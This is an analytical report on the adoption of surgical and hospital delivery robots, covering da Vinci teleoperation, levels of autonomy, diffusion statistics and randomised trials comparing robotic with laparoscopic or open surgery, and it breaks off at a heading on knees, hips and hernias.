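# Surgical and Hospital Robots: What Their Adoption Shows About the Pace of Embodied Automation

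## What do surgical robots and hospital delivery robots do, and how much do they do by themselves?

A surgical robot is a machine that holds instruments and moves them inside or against a patient's body. With the most common kind, a surgeon sits at a console a few steps from the operating table and steers every movement, which engineers call teleoperation. A hospital delivery robot is a motorised cabinet on wheels that carries medicines, meals, linen or laboratory samples through the corridors without a driver.

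The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the Californian company Intuitive (formerly Intuitive Surgical). Surgeons used it in more than 3.1 million operations in 2025 (Intuitive, *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally*, 2026).

### An operation with the da Vinci

In a robotic gallbladder removal, once the patient is asleep, the surgical team makes a few small cuts in the abdomen, inflates it with gas to make room, and puts a short tube, called a port, through each cut. Staff wheel a cart with three or four mechanical arms up to the table and attach the arms to the ports. One arm holds a camera, and the others hold instruments such as forceps, scissors, needle holders and tools that cut or seal tissue with electric current. The surgeon then leaves the table, sits at the console, looks into a viewer that shows the inside of the abdomen in three dimensions,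 and takes hold of a pair of finger controls.

Intuitive Surgical told investors in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2004) that sensors in its robot's controls register the surgeon's hand movements, and a computer turns them into movements of the instruments. A pedal lets the surgeon switch between arms, so one person can move the camera, hold tissue aside and cut. The instruments have a wrist-like joint near the tip, which lets the surgeon reach behind tissue and sew at an angle.

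The computer also changes the surgeon's movements before they reach the instruments. Motion scaling can make the instrument tip move less than the hand. Brassetti, Ragusa and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Surgery in Urology*, give the available range as 1:1 to 5:1. At 5:1, the surgeon's hand travels ten centimetres to move the tip two, which is slow but suits fine stitching. The software also filters out tremor, the slight shaking in every hand. Neither function starts a movement or decides where one should go, and the instruments stop if the surgeon lets go.

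In open surgery, the surgeon makes one large cut and works with both hands inside it, with a direct view and free movement of the wrists. The wound hurts, heals slowly and keeps the patient in hospital. Laparoscopic surgery needs only a few small cuts, but the surgeon has to use long, rigid instruments that pivot where they pass through the body wall, so the tip goes left when the hand goes right. The view is often flat, and somebody has to hold the camera still. Intuitive Surgical argued that these difficulties kept surgeons from using laparoscopy for complex operations, and Brassetti and colleagues likewise write that only a few experienced surgeons used it for the widest range of cases. The da Vinci keeps the small cuts but restores wrist movement and depth perception, and its instruments move in the same direction as the surgeon's hands. These features help the surgeon, but clinical trials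 are needed to show whether they also help the patient.

### Who stays at the table

In robotic surgery the surgeon works at a console away from the patient, so an assistant has to be at the bedside. *Bedside assistant models in robotic abdominal and pelvic surgery* (Gosavi, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the assistant's jobs: swapping instruments, suctioning fluid, holding tissue back, helping with stapling, removing the specimen, dealing with equipment faults and, in an emergency, helping to detach the robot quickly. Assistants do many of these jobs in laparoscopic surgery too, but the jobs matter more with a robot because the surgeon at the console cannot reach over and help.

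The bedside assistant's job is awkward. According to *Is high-quality robotic surgery a solo performance by the console surgeon?*, the assistant usually works from a flat monitor with ordinary instruments without wrists, while the surgeon sees a magnified 3D image. *Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery in the Era of Robotics* adds that assistants often stand wedged between the robot's arms, and that in an emergency they are effectively in charge until the surgeon returns to the table.

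Gosavi and colleagues found only three studies that compared different kinds of assistant, none of them randomised. In one study of 90 patients who had part of the rectum removed, the median operation took 213 minutes with a dedicated physician assistant at the bedside and 255 minutes without one. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the teams. Even in the faster group, a median of 92 minutes of the operation took place away from the console, so a large part of a robotic operation is manual work around the robot.

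An anaesthetist, nurses and technicians are also in the room. In *The robotic PIANO*, Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that one person performs the operation because one surgeon controls several arms.

### From robots that cut alone to robots that surgeons steer

Some of the earliest surgical robots acted more independently than the da Vinci. In the 1980s surgeons used an industrial arm, the PUMA 560, to position a needle for a brain biopsy. Probot, a later machine for removing prostate tissue, guided a rotating blade within a region that the computer had mapped from ultrasound scans. Brassetti and colleagues attribute Probot to a New Zealand firm, while *Robotic Transanal Total Mesorectal Excision (RTaTME)* attributes it to Imperial College London. Probot did not spread far. Its maps of enlarged prostates were inaccurate, and surgeons still had to stop the bleeding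 by hand.

With the machines that did spread, the surgeon made the decisions. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Computer Motion's AESOP, an arm that held the laparoscopic camera and moved it in response to a pedal or a spoken command. The company then added two instrument arms and a console to make ZEUS. In September 2001 a surgeon in New York used ZEUS to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg.

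The da Vinci descends from a Stanford Research Institute prototype that the US military backed, hoping surgeons could use it to operate on wounded soldiers from a safe distance. Intuitive Surgical, founded in 1995, reworked the design. According to the company, the FDA first cleared the da Vinci in 1997 for assisting surgery, and in July 2000 for performing it. Intuitive Surgical fought over patents with Computer Motion, which made the rival ZEUS robot, until June 2003, when it bought Computer Motion for about $148.5 million in stock. It then phased out ZEUS. By the end of 2003, Intuitive Surgical had sold 210 da Vinci systems.

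Brassetti and colleagues argue that robots steered by surgeons prevailed because surgery needs a doctor's sensitivity, empathy and judgement. But their account of Probot suggests more specific reasons, namely poor images and bleeding that the machine could not control.

### The levels of autonomy

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed a scale for how much a medical robot does by itself, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. The table lists the levels. The Level 3 example comes from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), because Yang and colleagues illustrated that level with an artificial leg.

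| Level | Division of work | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's movements | Teleoperated instruments, with or without motion scaling |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon controls the robot continuously; the robot guides or restrains | A software boundary that keeps a tool out of a protected area |
| 2: task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task; the robot carries it out | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go and the robot sews it |
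| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot draws up a plan; the surgeon approves it and watches | TSolution One, which plans and mills the bone for a knee or hip implant |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates while a senior surgeon supervises (hypothetical) |
| 5: full autonomy | No person is needed | A robot that does a whole operation alone (hypothetical) |

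The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for automation because the surgeon no longer controls the robot continuously. Instead, the surgeon gives a command, and the robot controls its own movements until the task is done.

Researchers disagree about how to label the da Vinci's level of autonomy. Yang and colleagues put a teleoperated robot with motion scaling at Level 0, because it still makes the movement the surgeon intended. Lee and colleagues, whose scale begins at Level 1, place robots under continuous surgeon control there, as do Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) in *Surgery 4.0*. The FDA writes in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a page for patients and doctors, that such a device is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control.

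Lee and colleagues identified 49 surgical robots in FDA records from 2015 to 2023. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Gumbs and colleagues put bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the laser reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set it up. But Level 4 as originally defined requires the robot to make medical decisions, and in both procedures the surgeon settles the plan beforehand, so Lee and colleagues' stricter count fits that definition better. Either way, the robots that act alone in operating rooms today do narrow, pre-planned tasks.

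### A robot with nobody at the controls

A delivery robot, by contrast, travels through the hospital by itself. A pharmacist, for example, loads a drawer and picks a ward on a touchscreen. The robot compares its sensor readings with a stored map of the building, chooses a route, slows down or steers around beds and visitors, and calls the lift over the hospital's wireless network. Support staff may help remotely if it gets stuck. On the ward, a nurse unlocks the drawer and takes out the medicines. A few models, called mobile manipulators, also have an arm for handling objects.

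The delivery robot is at least Level 2 by Yang and colleagues' test, since a person gives a single command and the robot works out the movements. It is therefore more autonomous than the surgical robot, even though it is a simpler machine. Yang and colleagues point out that the same level can involve very different technical challenges in different settings, and autonomy is easier to handle in a corridor. A delivery robot that is unsure can stop and wait, usually losing only a few minutes, while a surgical robot that stops when an artery is bleeding makes the situation worse.

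### What it would mean for a body to slow automation

Embodied automation is the automation of work that requires a machine to move and handle things in the physical world. A common view is that machines will take over this work long after they take over comparable desk work, because physical work requires a body.

Surgery is hard to compare with most desk work because it is dangerous, tightly regulated and slow to learn. If AI writes advertisements before it removes gallbladders, the danger of surgery could explain the order as well as the need for a physical body. A fairer comparison for an operation is desk work in the same hospital with similar stakes, such as reading a scan to decide whether a patient has cancer.

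The phrase "long after" also needs careful interpretation. New machines nearly always take some years to reach their users, so a lag of that length would be weak evidence of a durable brake. The lag would have to persist while the software keeps improving.

The hardest question is why hospitals are slow to automate physical work. The reason may be that robots are expensive, that proof of safety takes years, that staff need training, or that the building and the working day are organised around people. Most of these obstacles also delay software, so if they explain the slow pace, embodiment is not the cause.

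The "body" can mean hardware, such as arms, joints, wheels and cameras, or the skill of using that hardware on things that move, bend and bleed. The da Vinci's hardware is good enough for millions of operations a year, with the surgeon supplying the skill, so a lack of suitable arms cannot be what keeps those operations in human hands. Surgery can therefore support the embodiment claim only if "body" means the skill. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) explains that this skill is difficult because soft tissue changes shape unpredictably when an instrument pulls on it, tissue differs from patient to patient, and bleeding can start without warning. The AI assistants it discusses handle single subtasks, such as holding tissue taut, and cannot yet carry out a whole operation.

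### Three meanings of adoption

People who argue about the pace of automation often cite adoption figures, but "adoption" can mean machines sold, tasks the machines do themselves, or human labour saved, and a high figure for one is weak evidence of a high figure for the others.

The da Vinci surgical robot has sold very well, but it performs no part of an operation on its own. TSolution One mills bone by itself, though the surgeon must stay and watch the cutter and so is not freed for other work. Delivery robots do most of their task on their own, but hospitals have bought few of them.

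Labour saved is the hardest of the three to measure. AESOP replaced the assistant who held the camera. When Intuitive Surgical introduced a fourth arm for the da Vinci in 2003, it told investors that the arm might remove the need for an assistant surgeon. More than twenty years later, Gosavi and colleagues say that robots increase reliance on a skilled person at the bedside. Both can be true, since the extra arm does some of the work of holding tissue, while the surgeon's absence from the table creates other work. Marano and colleagues say more generally that moving a function to the console changes what everyone else has to watch for, anticipate and correct.

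A delivery robot saves short walks for many different nurses, porters and pharmacy staff, but people still have to load and unload it. Whether the hospital then needs fewer hours of work, or the same staff spend the saved minutes with patients, depends on how the wards organise their day.

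## How fast have surgical robots spread, and where?

Hospitals had 12,094 da Vinci robots at the end of September 2026, 12% more than a year before, according to SmartArena's *Intuitive Surgical v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšila tržby o 22 %* (2026), a Slovak news report on Intuitive's quarterly results. Manufacturers call this number the installed base. It grew by 384 in three months, from the 11,710 that Intuitive (2026) reported to investors for the end of June.

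Over the same three months Intuitive delivered 546 robots, up from 427 in the third quarter of 2025. The number in hospitals grew by only 384, so about 160 robots left, most of them probably older models returned when a new one arrived. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026) takes the deliveries as a sign that hospitals have money for equipment. Deliveries are the right figure for that, but they overstate how fast the robots are spreading by about 40%.

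### From 210 robots to 12,000

The number of da Vinci robots rose from the 210 that Intuitive Surgical had sold by the end of 2003 to 5,989 at the end of 2020, according to the company's fact sheet, *By the Numbers* (2021). That is an average growth rate of about 22% a year for seventeen years. The later figures in the table come from Intuitive's *Trended Unaudited Quarterly and Annual Procedures, Revenue, and Related Metrics* and its results for the end of 2025.

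| End of year | Da Vinci robots in hospitals | Increase over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,989 | |
| 2021 | 6,730 | 12% |
| 2022 | 7,544 | 12% |
| 2023 | 8,606 | 14% |
| 2024 | 9,902 | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,106 | 12% |

Percentage growth is lower than in the early years because the base is much larger, but the yearly increase has grown from 741 robots in 2021 to 1,204 in 2025.

The number of da Vinci operations nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, while the number of robots rose by 65%. Surgeons did about 1,594,000 operations in 2021, according to Opportimes' *The da Vinci Surgical System from Intuitive Surgical* (2022), and more than 3.1 million in 2025. Based on the average number of robots in place each year, that is roughly 250 operations per robot in 2021 and 295 in 2025, or a little over one each working day. Part of the increase comes from longer hours. MarketBeat's report on Intuitive's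 call with investors lists after-hours general surgery among the sources of US growth in 2025.

Surgeons had performed 8.5 million da Vinci operations by the end of 2020 and more than 20 million by the end of 2025, so more than half of the total took place in those last five years. The daily average rose from about 3,400 in 2020, when the pandemic forced hospitals to postpone many operations, to more than 10,000 in the third quarter of 2026. The 2026 figure appears to include lung biopsies with Ion, Intuitive's robot for steering a thin tube into the airways, but doctors did only about 140,000 of those in all of 2025, so they add little to it.

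Growth is slowing slightly. The number of da Vinci operations rose by about 18% in 2025, and in October 2026 Intuitive forecast a rise of 14% to 15% for the whole year.

### Which operations surgeons now do with a robot

The share of each kind of operation done with a robot is a better measure of diffusion than the number of robots, which doesn't show how often surgeons who have access to one use it. Truveta's *Rising use of robotic-assisted surgery in hysterectomy, cholecystectomy, and inguinal hernia repair* (2026) gives these shares for the United States. Truveta, a company that pools patient records from American health systems, analysed 1,068,653 operations from January 2018 to October 2025. These were 549,959 gallbladder removals, 308,810 hysterectomies (removals of the womb) and 209,884 repairs of groin hernias, in which tissue bulges through a weak spot in the lower abdomen. Truveta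 counted an operation as robotic if the patient's record for that day included a code for a robotic procedure or mentioned a robotic device.

Between 2018 and 2025, the share of hysterectomies done robotically rose from 39.4% to 50.6%, and the share of groin hernia repairs rose from 33.4% to 54.8%. The share rose most for gallbladder removals, from 4.9% to 33.1%.

The gallbladder figures suggest that hardware did not set the pace of adoption. Surgeons had known since the ZEUS operation of 2001 that a robot could be used to remove a gallbladder, but most did not think it was worth using for that operation. In 2018, American surgeons used a robot for fewer than one in twenty keyhole gallbladder removals, while using the same robots for two in five hysterectomies, including cancer operations. Over the next seven years, the robotic share of keyhole gallbladder removals rose to a third.

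Truveta's figures cover only keyhole operations, with or without a robot, and leave out open surgery. If half of a hospital's hernia repairs were open, a robotic share of 54.8% by Truveta's method would be about 27% of all its repairs. The figures also don't show whether a robotic operation replaced an open one or an ordinary laparoscopic one, which matters a great deal to the patient.

The earlier *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures* (Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick, 2020) followed patients at 73 Michigan hospitals and included open surgery in its count. The robotic share of general surgery (hernias, gallbladders, bowels and the like) rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018. The laparoscopic share of a hospital's operations had been rising by 1.3 percentage points a year before it started robotic surgery, but fell by 0.3 points a year afterwards. So robotic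 surgery took over some of the growth that laparoscopy would probably have had, and some robotic patients would have had the small cuts of laparoscopy anyway. Hospitals chose when to start, and other things may have changed at the same time, but the reversal is hard to explain without the robot.

### How long would full adoption take?

It is hard to compare how fast robots have spread in different operations, because both percentage growth and percentage-point gains depend on the starting share. Truveta reports that the robotic share of gallbladder removals grew by 575.5% and that of hysterectomies by 28.4%, but the gallbladder share started at only 4.9%, while the hysterectomy share started at 39.4% and had much less room to multiply. Percentage points can mislead too, since a new method usually gains few points at the start, when hardly anyone uses it, and few at the end, when hardly anyone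 is left to adopt it.

Students of diffusion often deal with this by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. It rests on odds instead of shares. If p is the share of operations that surgeons do with a robot, the odds are p / (1 − p), the number of robotic operations for each one without a robot. The curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount, r, every year:

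log(p / (1 − p)) = a + r × t

Here t is the number of years and a sets the starting point. For gallbladder removal, the odds in 2018 were 0.049 / 0.951, or about 0.05, which is one robotic operation for every nineteen non-robotic ones. In 2025 they were 0.331 / 0.669, or about 0.49, which is one for every two. The natural logarithm of the odds rose from −2.97 to −0.70, an increase of 2.26 over seven years, so r is about 0.32. This means the odds grew by about 38% a year.

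The same r gives the time between any other two shares on the curve. The odds are 1 to 9 at a share of 10% and 9 to 1 at 90%, so they must grow 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/r years.

| Operation | Robotic share in 2018 | Robotic share in 2025 | r per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 4.9% | 33.1% | 0.32 | 14 |
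| Groin hernia repair | 33.4% | 54.8% | 0.13 | 35 |
| Hysterectomy | 39.4% | 50.6% | 0.06 | 68 |

On this curve, the robotic share for gallbladder removal would pass 50% in about 2027 and 90% in about 2034. The Michigan figures for general surgery give a similar speed (an r of about 0.38), even though they include open operations and come from an earlier period.

The figures of 35 and 68 years are not forecasts, because they assume that every operation will eventually be robotic, which may be false. Some hospitals will never have enough patients to keep a robot busy, some surgeons are quick and content with hand-held instruments, and a half-hour operation gains little from a machine that staff first have to wheel in and attach. If the robotic share has a ceiling of, say, 60%, its growth will slow as it nears 60%, and a curve drawn with a 100% ceiling will make the technology look slower to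 spread than it is.

The formula can include a ceiling if the 1 is replaced with K, the highest robotic share that the operation will ever reach, so that the odds become p / (K − p). If K is 60%, hernia repair has an r of 0.30, almost the same as gallbladder removal, and its robotic share takes about 14 years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. If K is 55%, hysterectomy has an r of 0.22 and the same rise takes about 20 years. Two data points cannot determine K, because a slow rise towards 100% and a fast rise towards 55% can pass through both.

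Other evidence suggests that the robotic share of hernia repairs has a ceiling, or at least that its growth has slowed markedly. In Michigan, the robotic share of groin hernia repairs rose from 0.7% in 2012 to 28.8% in 2018. That is a logistic growth rate (r) of about 0.68 per year, five times the rate in Truveta's data for the following years. The Michigan study covers only one state and counted open repairs, but a difference in method is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

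Truveta's shares for the whole period provide another check on the curves. If hernia repair had followed the curve without a ceiling, its eight yearly shares would average about 44%. Surgeons actually used a robot in 49.0% of the hernia repairs Truveta counted, so the share must have risen quickly at first and slowly later, unless the records contain far more operations from recent years. The curve without a ceiling fits gallbladder removal well, with a predicted average of 16.0% and an actual share of 16.4%. The check can't distinguish between the two curves for hysterectomy, because both come within one percentage point of the actual 45.6%.

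The ceiling on robot use differs between groups of surgeons. Specialists in gynaecological cancer did 66.7% of their keyhole hysterectomies with a robot, compared with 37.2% for specialists in pelvic floor repair. American surgeons now use a robot for well over four in five prostate removals, the operation that first made the da Vinci popular. The robot is most common where surgeons have to cut and sew deep in the narrow pelvis. Gallbladder removal is simpler, and surgeons had already mastered it with laparoscopy, so the recent speed of robot adoption there is a poor guide to where it will level off.

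### Differences between countries

The United States had 4,139 of the 6,730 da Vinci systems in place at the end of 2021, according to Opportimes. Europe had 1,199, Asia had 1,050 and the rest of the world had 342. That is roughly one robot for every 80,000 people in the United States, 600,000 in Europe, 4.5 million in Asia and six million elsewhere. The last group includes Canada and Australia as well as most of Africa, so the poorest countries have fewer robots per person than its average suggests.

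Use has been growing faster outside the United States. According to MarketBeat, da Vinci operations grew in 2025 by 15% in the United States, 21% in Europe, 24% in Asia and 27% in the remaining markets. American surgeons still did more than 2 million of the operations, compared with just over 1.1 million everywhere else. That is about one operation a year for every 170 Americans and one for every 7,000 people elsewhere. If the 2025 growth rates held, the rest of the world, with more than twenty times the population, would match the American total in about nine years.

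In the United States, most of the growth in robotic operations came from general surgery, where they increased by 18% in 2025, while Intuitive describes the growth abroad as spread across many specialties. American surgeons had moved most prostate removals to the robot years earlier, and the remaining room for growth was in common operations such as gallbladder removal and hernia repair. Other health systems are adding several kinds of operation at once, often because a public insurer agrees to pay. Japan's national insurance began covering robotic prostate removal in 2012 and added a dozen other operations in 2018.

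Totals for the da Vinci understate how far robotic surgery has spread, probably most of all in China, because Intuitive's installed base excludes other companies' robots. Intuitive sells in China through a joint venture with Shanghai Fosun Pharmaceutical, and it names Chinese manufacturers among the competitors that could hurt its business. One of them, MicroPort MedBot, makes a teleoperated robot called Toumai. Western rivals include CMR Surgical in Britain and Medtronic in the United States.

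NHS England announced in June 2025 that it expected robot-assisted operations to rise from 70,000 in 2023/24 to half a million by 2035. Within ten years, nine in ten keyhole operations would involve a robot, up from one in five. Meeting that target on a logistic curve would require an r of 0.36, slightly higher than for American gallbladder removal since 2018. Robotic surgery has spread that fast before, but only from a low starting point. Growth in robot use for American hernia repair slowed well short of 90%, and the English plan leaves no room for a similar slowdown.

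### Who is left out

In the United States, the gap in robot use between urban and rural patients is fairly small. In Truveta's records, surgeons used robots in 49.5% of keyhole hysterectomies for urban patients and 43.9% for rural patients. The figures were 18.0% and 16.5% for gallbladder removal, and 53.2% and 51.3% for hernia repair.

These gaps probably understate the difference in access. Truveta sorted patients by where they live, not where they had surgery, so a farmer who drives three hours to a city hospital for a robotic operation counts as a rural patient who had robotic surgery, and the burden of the trip doesn't show up. The data also exclude open operations, so they miss patients whose local hospital offered only open surgery. Truveta had no measure of hospital size, insurance cover or whether the hospital owned a robot.

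Small hospitals have difficulty making full use of a surgical robot. The average da Vinci was used in about 295 operations in 2025. A hospital with 80 suitable patients a year would use one about a quarter as much, and its surgeons would get little practice on it. Truveta lists money, staff training and patient numbers as likely barriers for rural hospitals.

Patients who have other illnesses are more likely to have a robotic operation. Truveta scored each patient's chronic conditions on a standard index. Among women with a score of zero or less, 40.9% of hysterectomies were robotic, compared with 57.6% among those with a score of 11 or more. The robotic share was also higher for older women, at 59.4% for those aged 65 and over and 34.0% for those aged 18 to 24. The difference between healthier and sicker patients was much smaller for gallbladder removals, with about 15% robotic for the healthiest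 patients and 19% for the sickest.

Surgeons may be choosing the robot for difficult cases, as Truveta suggests, or sicker patients may end up in large hospitals, which are more likely to own one. Under the second explanation, access to robotic surgery depends on which hospital treats the patient. Either explanation would make it hard to compare the results of robotic and ordinary operations without a trial.

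How much a patient loses by not having a robot depends on what the surgeon does instead. Truveta's review of earlier research found that robotic and laparoscopic operations generally have similar rates of major complications and readmission, so the patients who lose most are those who get open surgery. Laparoscopy has been the normal way to remove a gallbladder for decades, so a hospital without a robot can usually still do the operation through small cuts. The loss is greater for operations that many surgeons find too difficult to do laparoscopically, such as removing part of the rectum, because the patient may get a large cut. A robot can allow some of these operations to be done through small cuts, but so can training more surgeons in laparoscopy, which was becoming more common in Michigan until the robots arrived.

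The da Vinci surgical robot was in hospitals in 67 countries at the end of 2020. During 2021, surgeons passed 10 million total operations with it. By then Intuitive, its maker, counted more than 6,500 robots, about 500 more than at the start of the year, but still in 67 countries, so the new machines had gone to countries that already had some.

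## Do patients do better when a robot is used?

If patients do better after robotic surgery than after open surgery, the reason may only be the smaller cuts, which laparoscopy also offers. To find out whether the robot itself helps, researchers have to compare it with laparoscopy or another tool that does the same job.

The fairest comparison is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the robot, so that the groups are alike apart from the operation. A superiority trial tests whether the robot is better, while a non-inferiority trial tests only whether it is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Unlike in drug trials, the result also depends on how practised each surgeon is with each tool.

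### Rectal cancer

Surgeons treat rectal cancer by removing all or part of the rectum in one piece with the fatty tissue around it. If they tear that tissue or cut too close to the tumour, cancer cells may stay behind and grow again in the pelvis (local recurrence). The nerves that control the bladder and sexual function run close by. Because surgeons must work deep in the pelvis, this operation ought to be among the most likely to benefit from the robot's wristed instruments.

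In the ROLARR trial, published in 2017, researchers randomly assigned 471 patients at 29 hospitals in 10 countries to robotic or laparoscopic surgery. The main measure was conversion, which means that the surgeon switches partway through from small cuts to opening the abdomen. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* (2025), a review of trials across several kinds of surgery, reports that ROLARR surgeons converted 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the laparoscopic ones. Chance could explain that gap (P = 0.16). Bladder and sexual function six months later did not differ significantly either.

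REAL, a Chinese trial, was larger and had a different main measure, local recurrence within three years. Surgeons at 11 hospitals operated on patients with tumours in the middle or lower rectum, and the analysis included 1,171 of the 1,240 patients randomised. According to *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026), a summary from the European Society of Coloproctology, the cancer came back in the pelvis in 1.6% of the robotic group and 4.0% of the laparoscopic group. After three years, 87.2% of the robotic group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 83.4% of the laparoscopic group. The hazard ratio for relapse or death was 0.74, meaning the risk at any given time was about a quarter lower in the robotic group.

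BJS Academy's *Robotic vs laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer* (2025) misprints the P value for that hazard ratio as 0.4 instead of 0.04. A P value of 0.4 would mean almost no evidence of a difference, and it is impossible with the 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.98, which excludes 1, the value for no difference. ESCP gives 0.04, and calculating the P value from the interval gives nearly the same figure.

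REAL's earlier results suggest how the robot might have prevented recurrences. BJS Academy's *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)* (2023) reports that pathologists found cancer at or very near the cut edge in 4.0% of robotic specimens and 7.2% of laparoscopic ones. Complications after surgery were also less common with the robot, at 16.2% compared with 23.1%. Robotic patients reported better urinary function for a year, though they may have known which operation they had had. The finding about the cut edges is more trustworthy because the pathologists did not know which operation had been used.

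The gain is real but small in absolute terms. With a difference of 2.4 percentage points, surgeons would have to operate on about 42 patients with the robot instead of laparoscopically to prevent one local recurrence in three years. There were roughly 9 recurrences in the robotic group and 23 in the laparoscopic group, so a handful more in the robotic group would have made the difference statistically insignificant. Overall survival was not significantly different, at 94.7% with the robot and 93.0% with laparoscopy.

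The most obvious reason REAL and ROLARR came out differently is the surgeons' experience, since a trial's results partly reflect inexperience when some of its surgeons are new to the robot. ROLARR's surgeons varied in how much robotic surgery they had done, according to *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer*, and *Essential Updates 2024–2026* adds that the trial took place in an early phase of robotic surgery. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* (Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão, 2026) notes that REAL admitted only surgeons who had completed their learning curve.

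The two results also conflict less than they seem to. ROLARR's adjusted odds ratio for conversion was 0.61, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.21. That range runs from a 69% cut in the odds of conversion to a 21% rise, so ROLARR left open whether the robot affects conversion. The trial was also too small to measure recurrence.

*Resection quality and oncologic outcomes after robotic versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision* (Gosavi, Smith and colleagues, 2026) pooled four trials of middle and low rectal tumours, with 1,952 patients. Per 1,000 patients, robotic surgery reduced conversions to open surgery from 31 to 13 and cancer near the cut edge from 66 to 39. Laparoscopic surgeons in these trials converted only about 3% of operations, compared with 12.2% in ROLARR, so the robot was being compared with very skilled laparoscopic surgery. Overall complications after the operation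 did not clearly differ between the two methods.

Local recurrence fell from 42 to 19 per 1,000, but only two trials measured it, and REAL supplied more than three quarters of those patients. All four trials took place in China or South Korea. Silva-Vaz and colleagues cite two groups of European patients who had robotic surgery at experienced hospitals. Local recurrence within about three years was 2.9% in one group and 3.8% in the other, closer to REAL's laparoscopic result than to its robotic result of 1.6%. This doesn't contradict REAL, because the European patients may have had more advanced cancer and neither group had a laparoscopic comparison. Still, a European hospital should not expect a rate as low as 1.6%. Silva-Vaz and colleagues recommend the robot as the preferred keyhole method for these tumours in expert centres, and expert laparoscopy where a hospital has too few patients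 or too little experience.

### Bladder, pancreas and oesophagus

Two well-known trials have compared robotic with open surgery for removing the bladder in cancer patients. In RAZOR, an American trial of 350 patients published in 2018, the cancer had not progressed after two years in 72.3% of the robotic group and 71.6% of the open group, well within the trial's 15-point non-inferiority margin. In iROC, a British trial of 338 patients published in 2022, the median patient spent 82 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital after robotic surgery and 80 after open surgery. Wound problems and blood clots were also less common in the robotic group. The two-day gain is modest, and because neither trial had a laparoscopic group, it is unclear how much of it came from the smaller cuts rather than the robot itself.

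The same difficulty affects PORTAL, a trial of pancreatoduodenectomy, one of the hardest abdominal operations. The surgeon removes the head of the pancreas with part of the bowel and bile duct, then rejoins what is left. The *BMJ* published the results in 2026, and Institut national du cancer's *Robotic versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy (PORTAL)* reproduces them. Seven Chinese hospitals randomised 268 patients between June 2020 and November 2024, and 254 of them had the operation and completed follow-up.

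PORTAL's main measure was the time to functional recovery. Patients had recovered when they could control their pain without injected painkillers, eat at least half their normal food without a drip, and move about unaided, and had no active infection in the abdomen. Averaged over the first 40 days, recovery took 12.1 days after robotic surgery and 16.0 days after open surgery. The difference was 3.9 days (confidence interval 2.2 to 5.6), so recovery after robotic surgery was faster as well as non-inferior.

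Patients in the robotic group also had shorter hospital stays (a median of 13 days, against 16 for the open group), although their operations took 30 minutes longer. Complications that needed at least drug treatment affected 23.5% of the robotic group and 34.4% of the open group, a difference of borderline statistical significance. One patient in the robotic group and three in the open group died within 90 days, too few to draw any conclusion about deaths.

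Any savings from earlier discharge did not cover the cost of the robot. The median hospital bill, including readmissions, was ¥130,905 (about £14,400) with the robot and ¥108,071 without it. The difference was ¥22,834 (about £2,500), an increase of 21%, with a confidence interval of ¥16,744 to ¥30,522.

PORTAL's results apply to hospitals that do this operation often. The trial's published plan, *Robotic versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy for Pancreatic and Periampullary Tumors (PORTAL)*, required each hospital to do more than 20 robotic and more than 100 open pancreatoduodenectomies a year. Patients did not know which operation they had had, which matters when recovery is judged partly by how much pain they report.

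Laparoscopy can speed up recovery from pancreatic surgery too. *Laparoscopic versus open pancreatoduodenectomy for periampullary tumors* reports a trial in which patients recovered in 7.7 days after laparoscopic surgery and 9.0 after open surgery. Subtracting one trial's gain from the other's would not show the robot's contribution, because the open-surgery patients in the two trials recovered at such different speeds that the hospitals or the definitions of recovery must have differed. Only a direct comparison of robotic and laparoscopic surgery could isolate the robot's effect.

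Moon (2026), in *Robot-assisted versus conventional minimally invasive oesophagectomy for oesophageal squamous cell carcinoma (RAMIE)*, summarises a non-inferiority trial in 362 patients with cancer of the gullet, all of whom had keyhole surgery, with or without a robot. Moon calls five-year survival "similar" and non-inferiority confirmed. But the hazard ratio for death was 0.71, with a confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.97, entirely below 1, so on these figures the patients who had robotic surgery lived longer.

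The survival difference in favor of robotic surgery is larger than "similar" implies, but there are reasons to be careful with it. The trial was designed to rule out harm, and the upper end of the interval is only just below 1. Conversions and complications were about as common in both groups, so they don't explain why more robotic patients would be alive five years later.

An earlier Asian trial of 203 patients, REVATE, offers one possible explanation. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* reports that surgeons using a robot cleared the lymph nodes beside a nerve to the voice box in 88.3% of patients, compared with 69% for surgeons without one. The nerve was permanently damaged in 5.8% of patients with the robot and 20% without it. Leaks where the surgeon had joined the gullet to the stomach were more common with the robot (11.7% against 6%), but the difference was not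 statistically significant.

### Knees, hips and hernias

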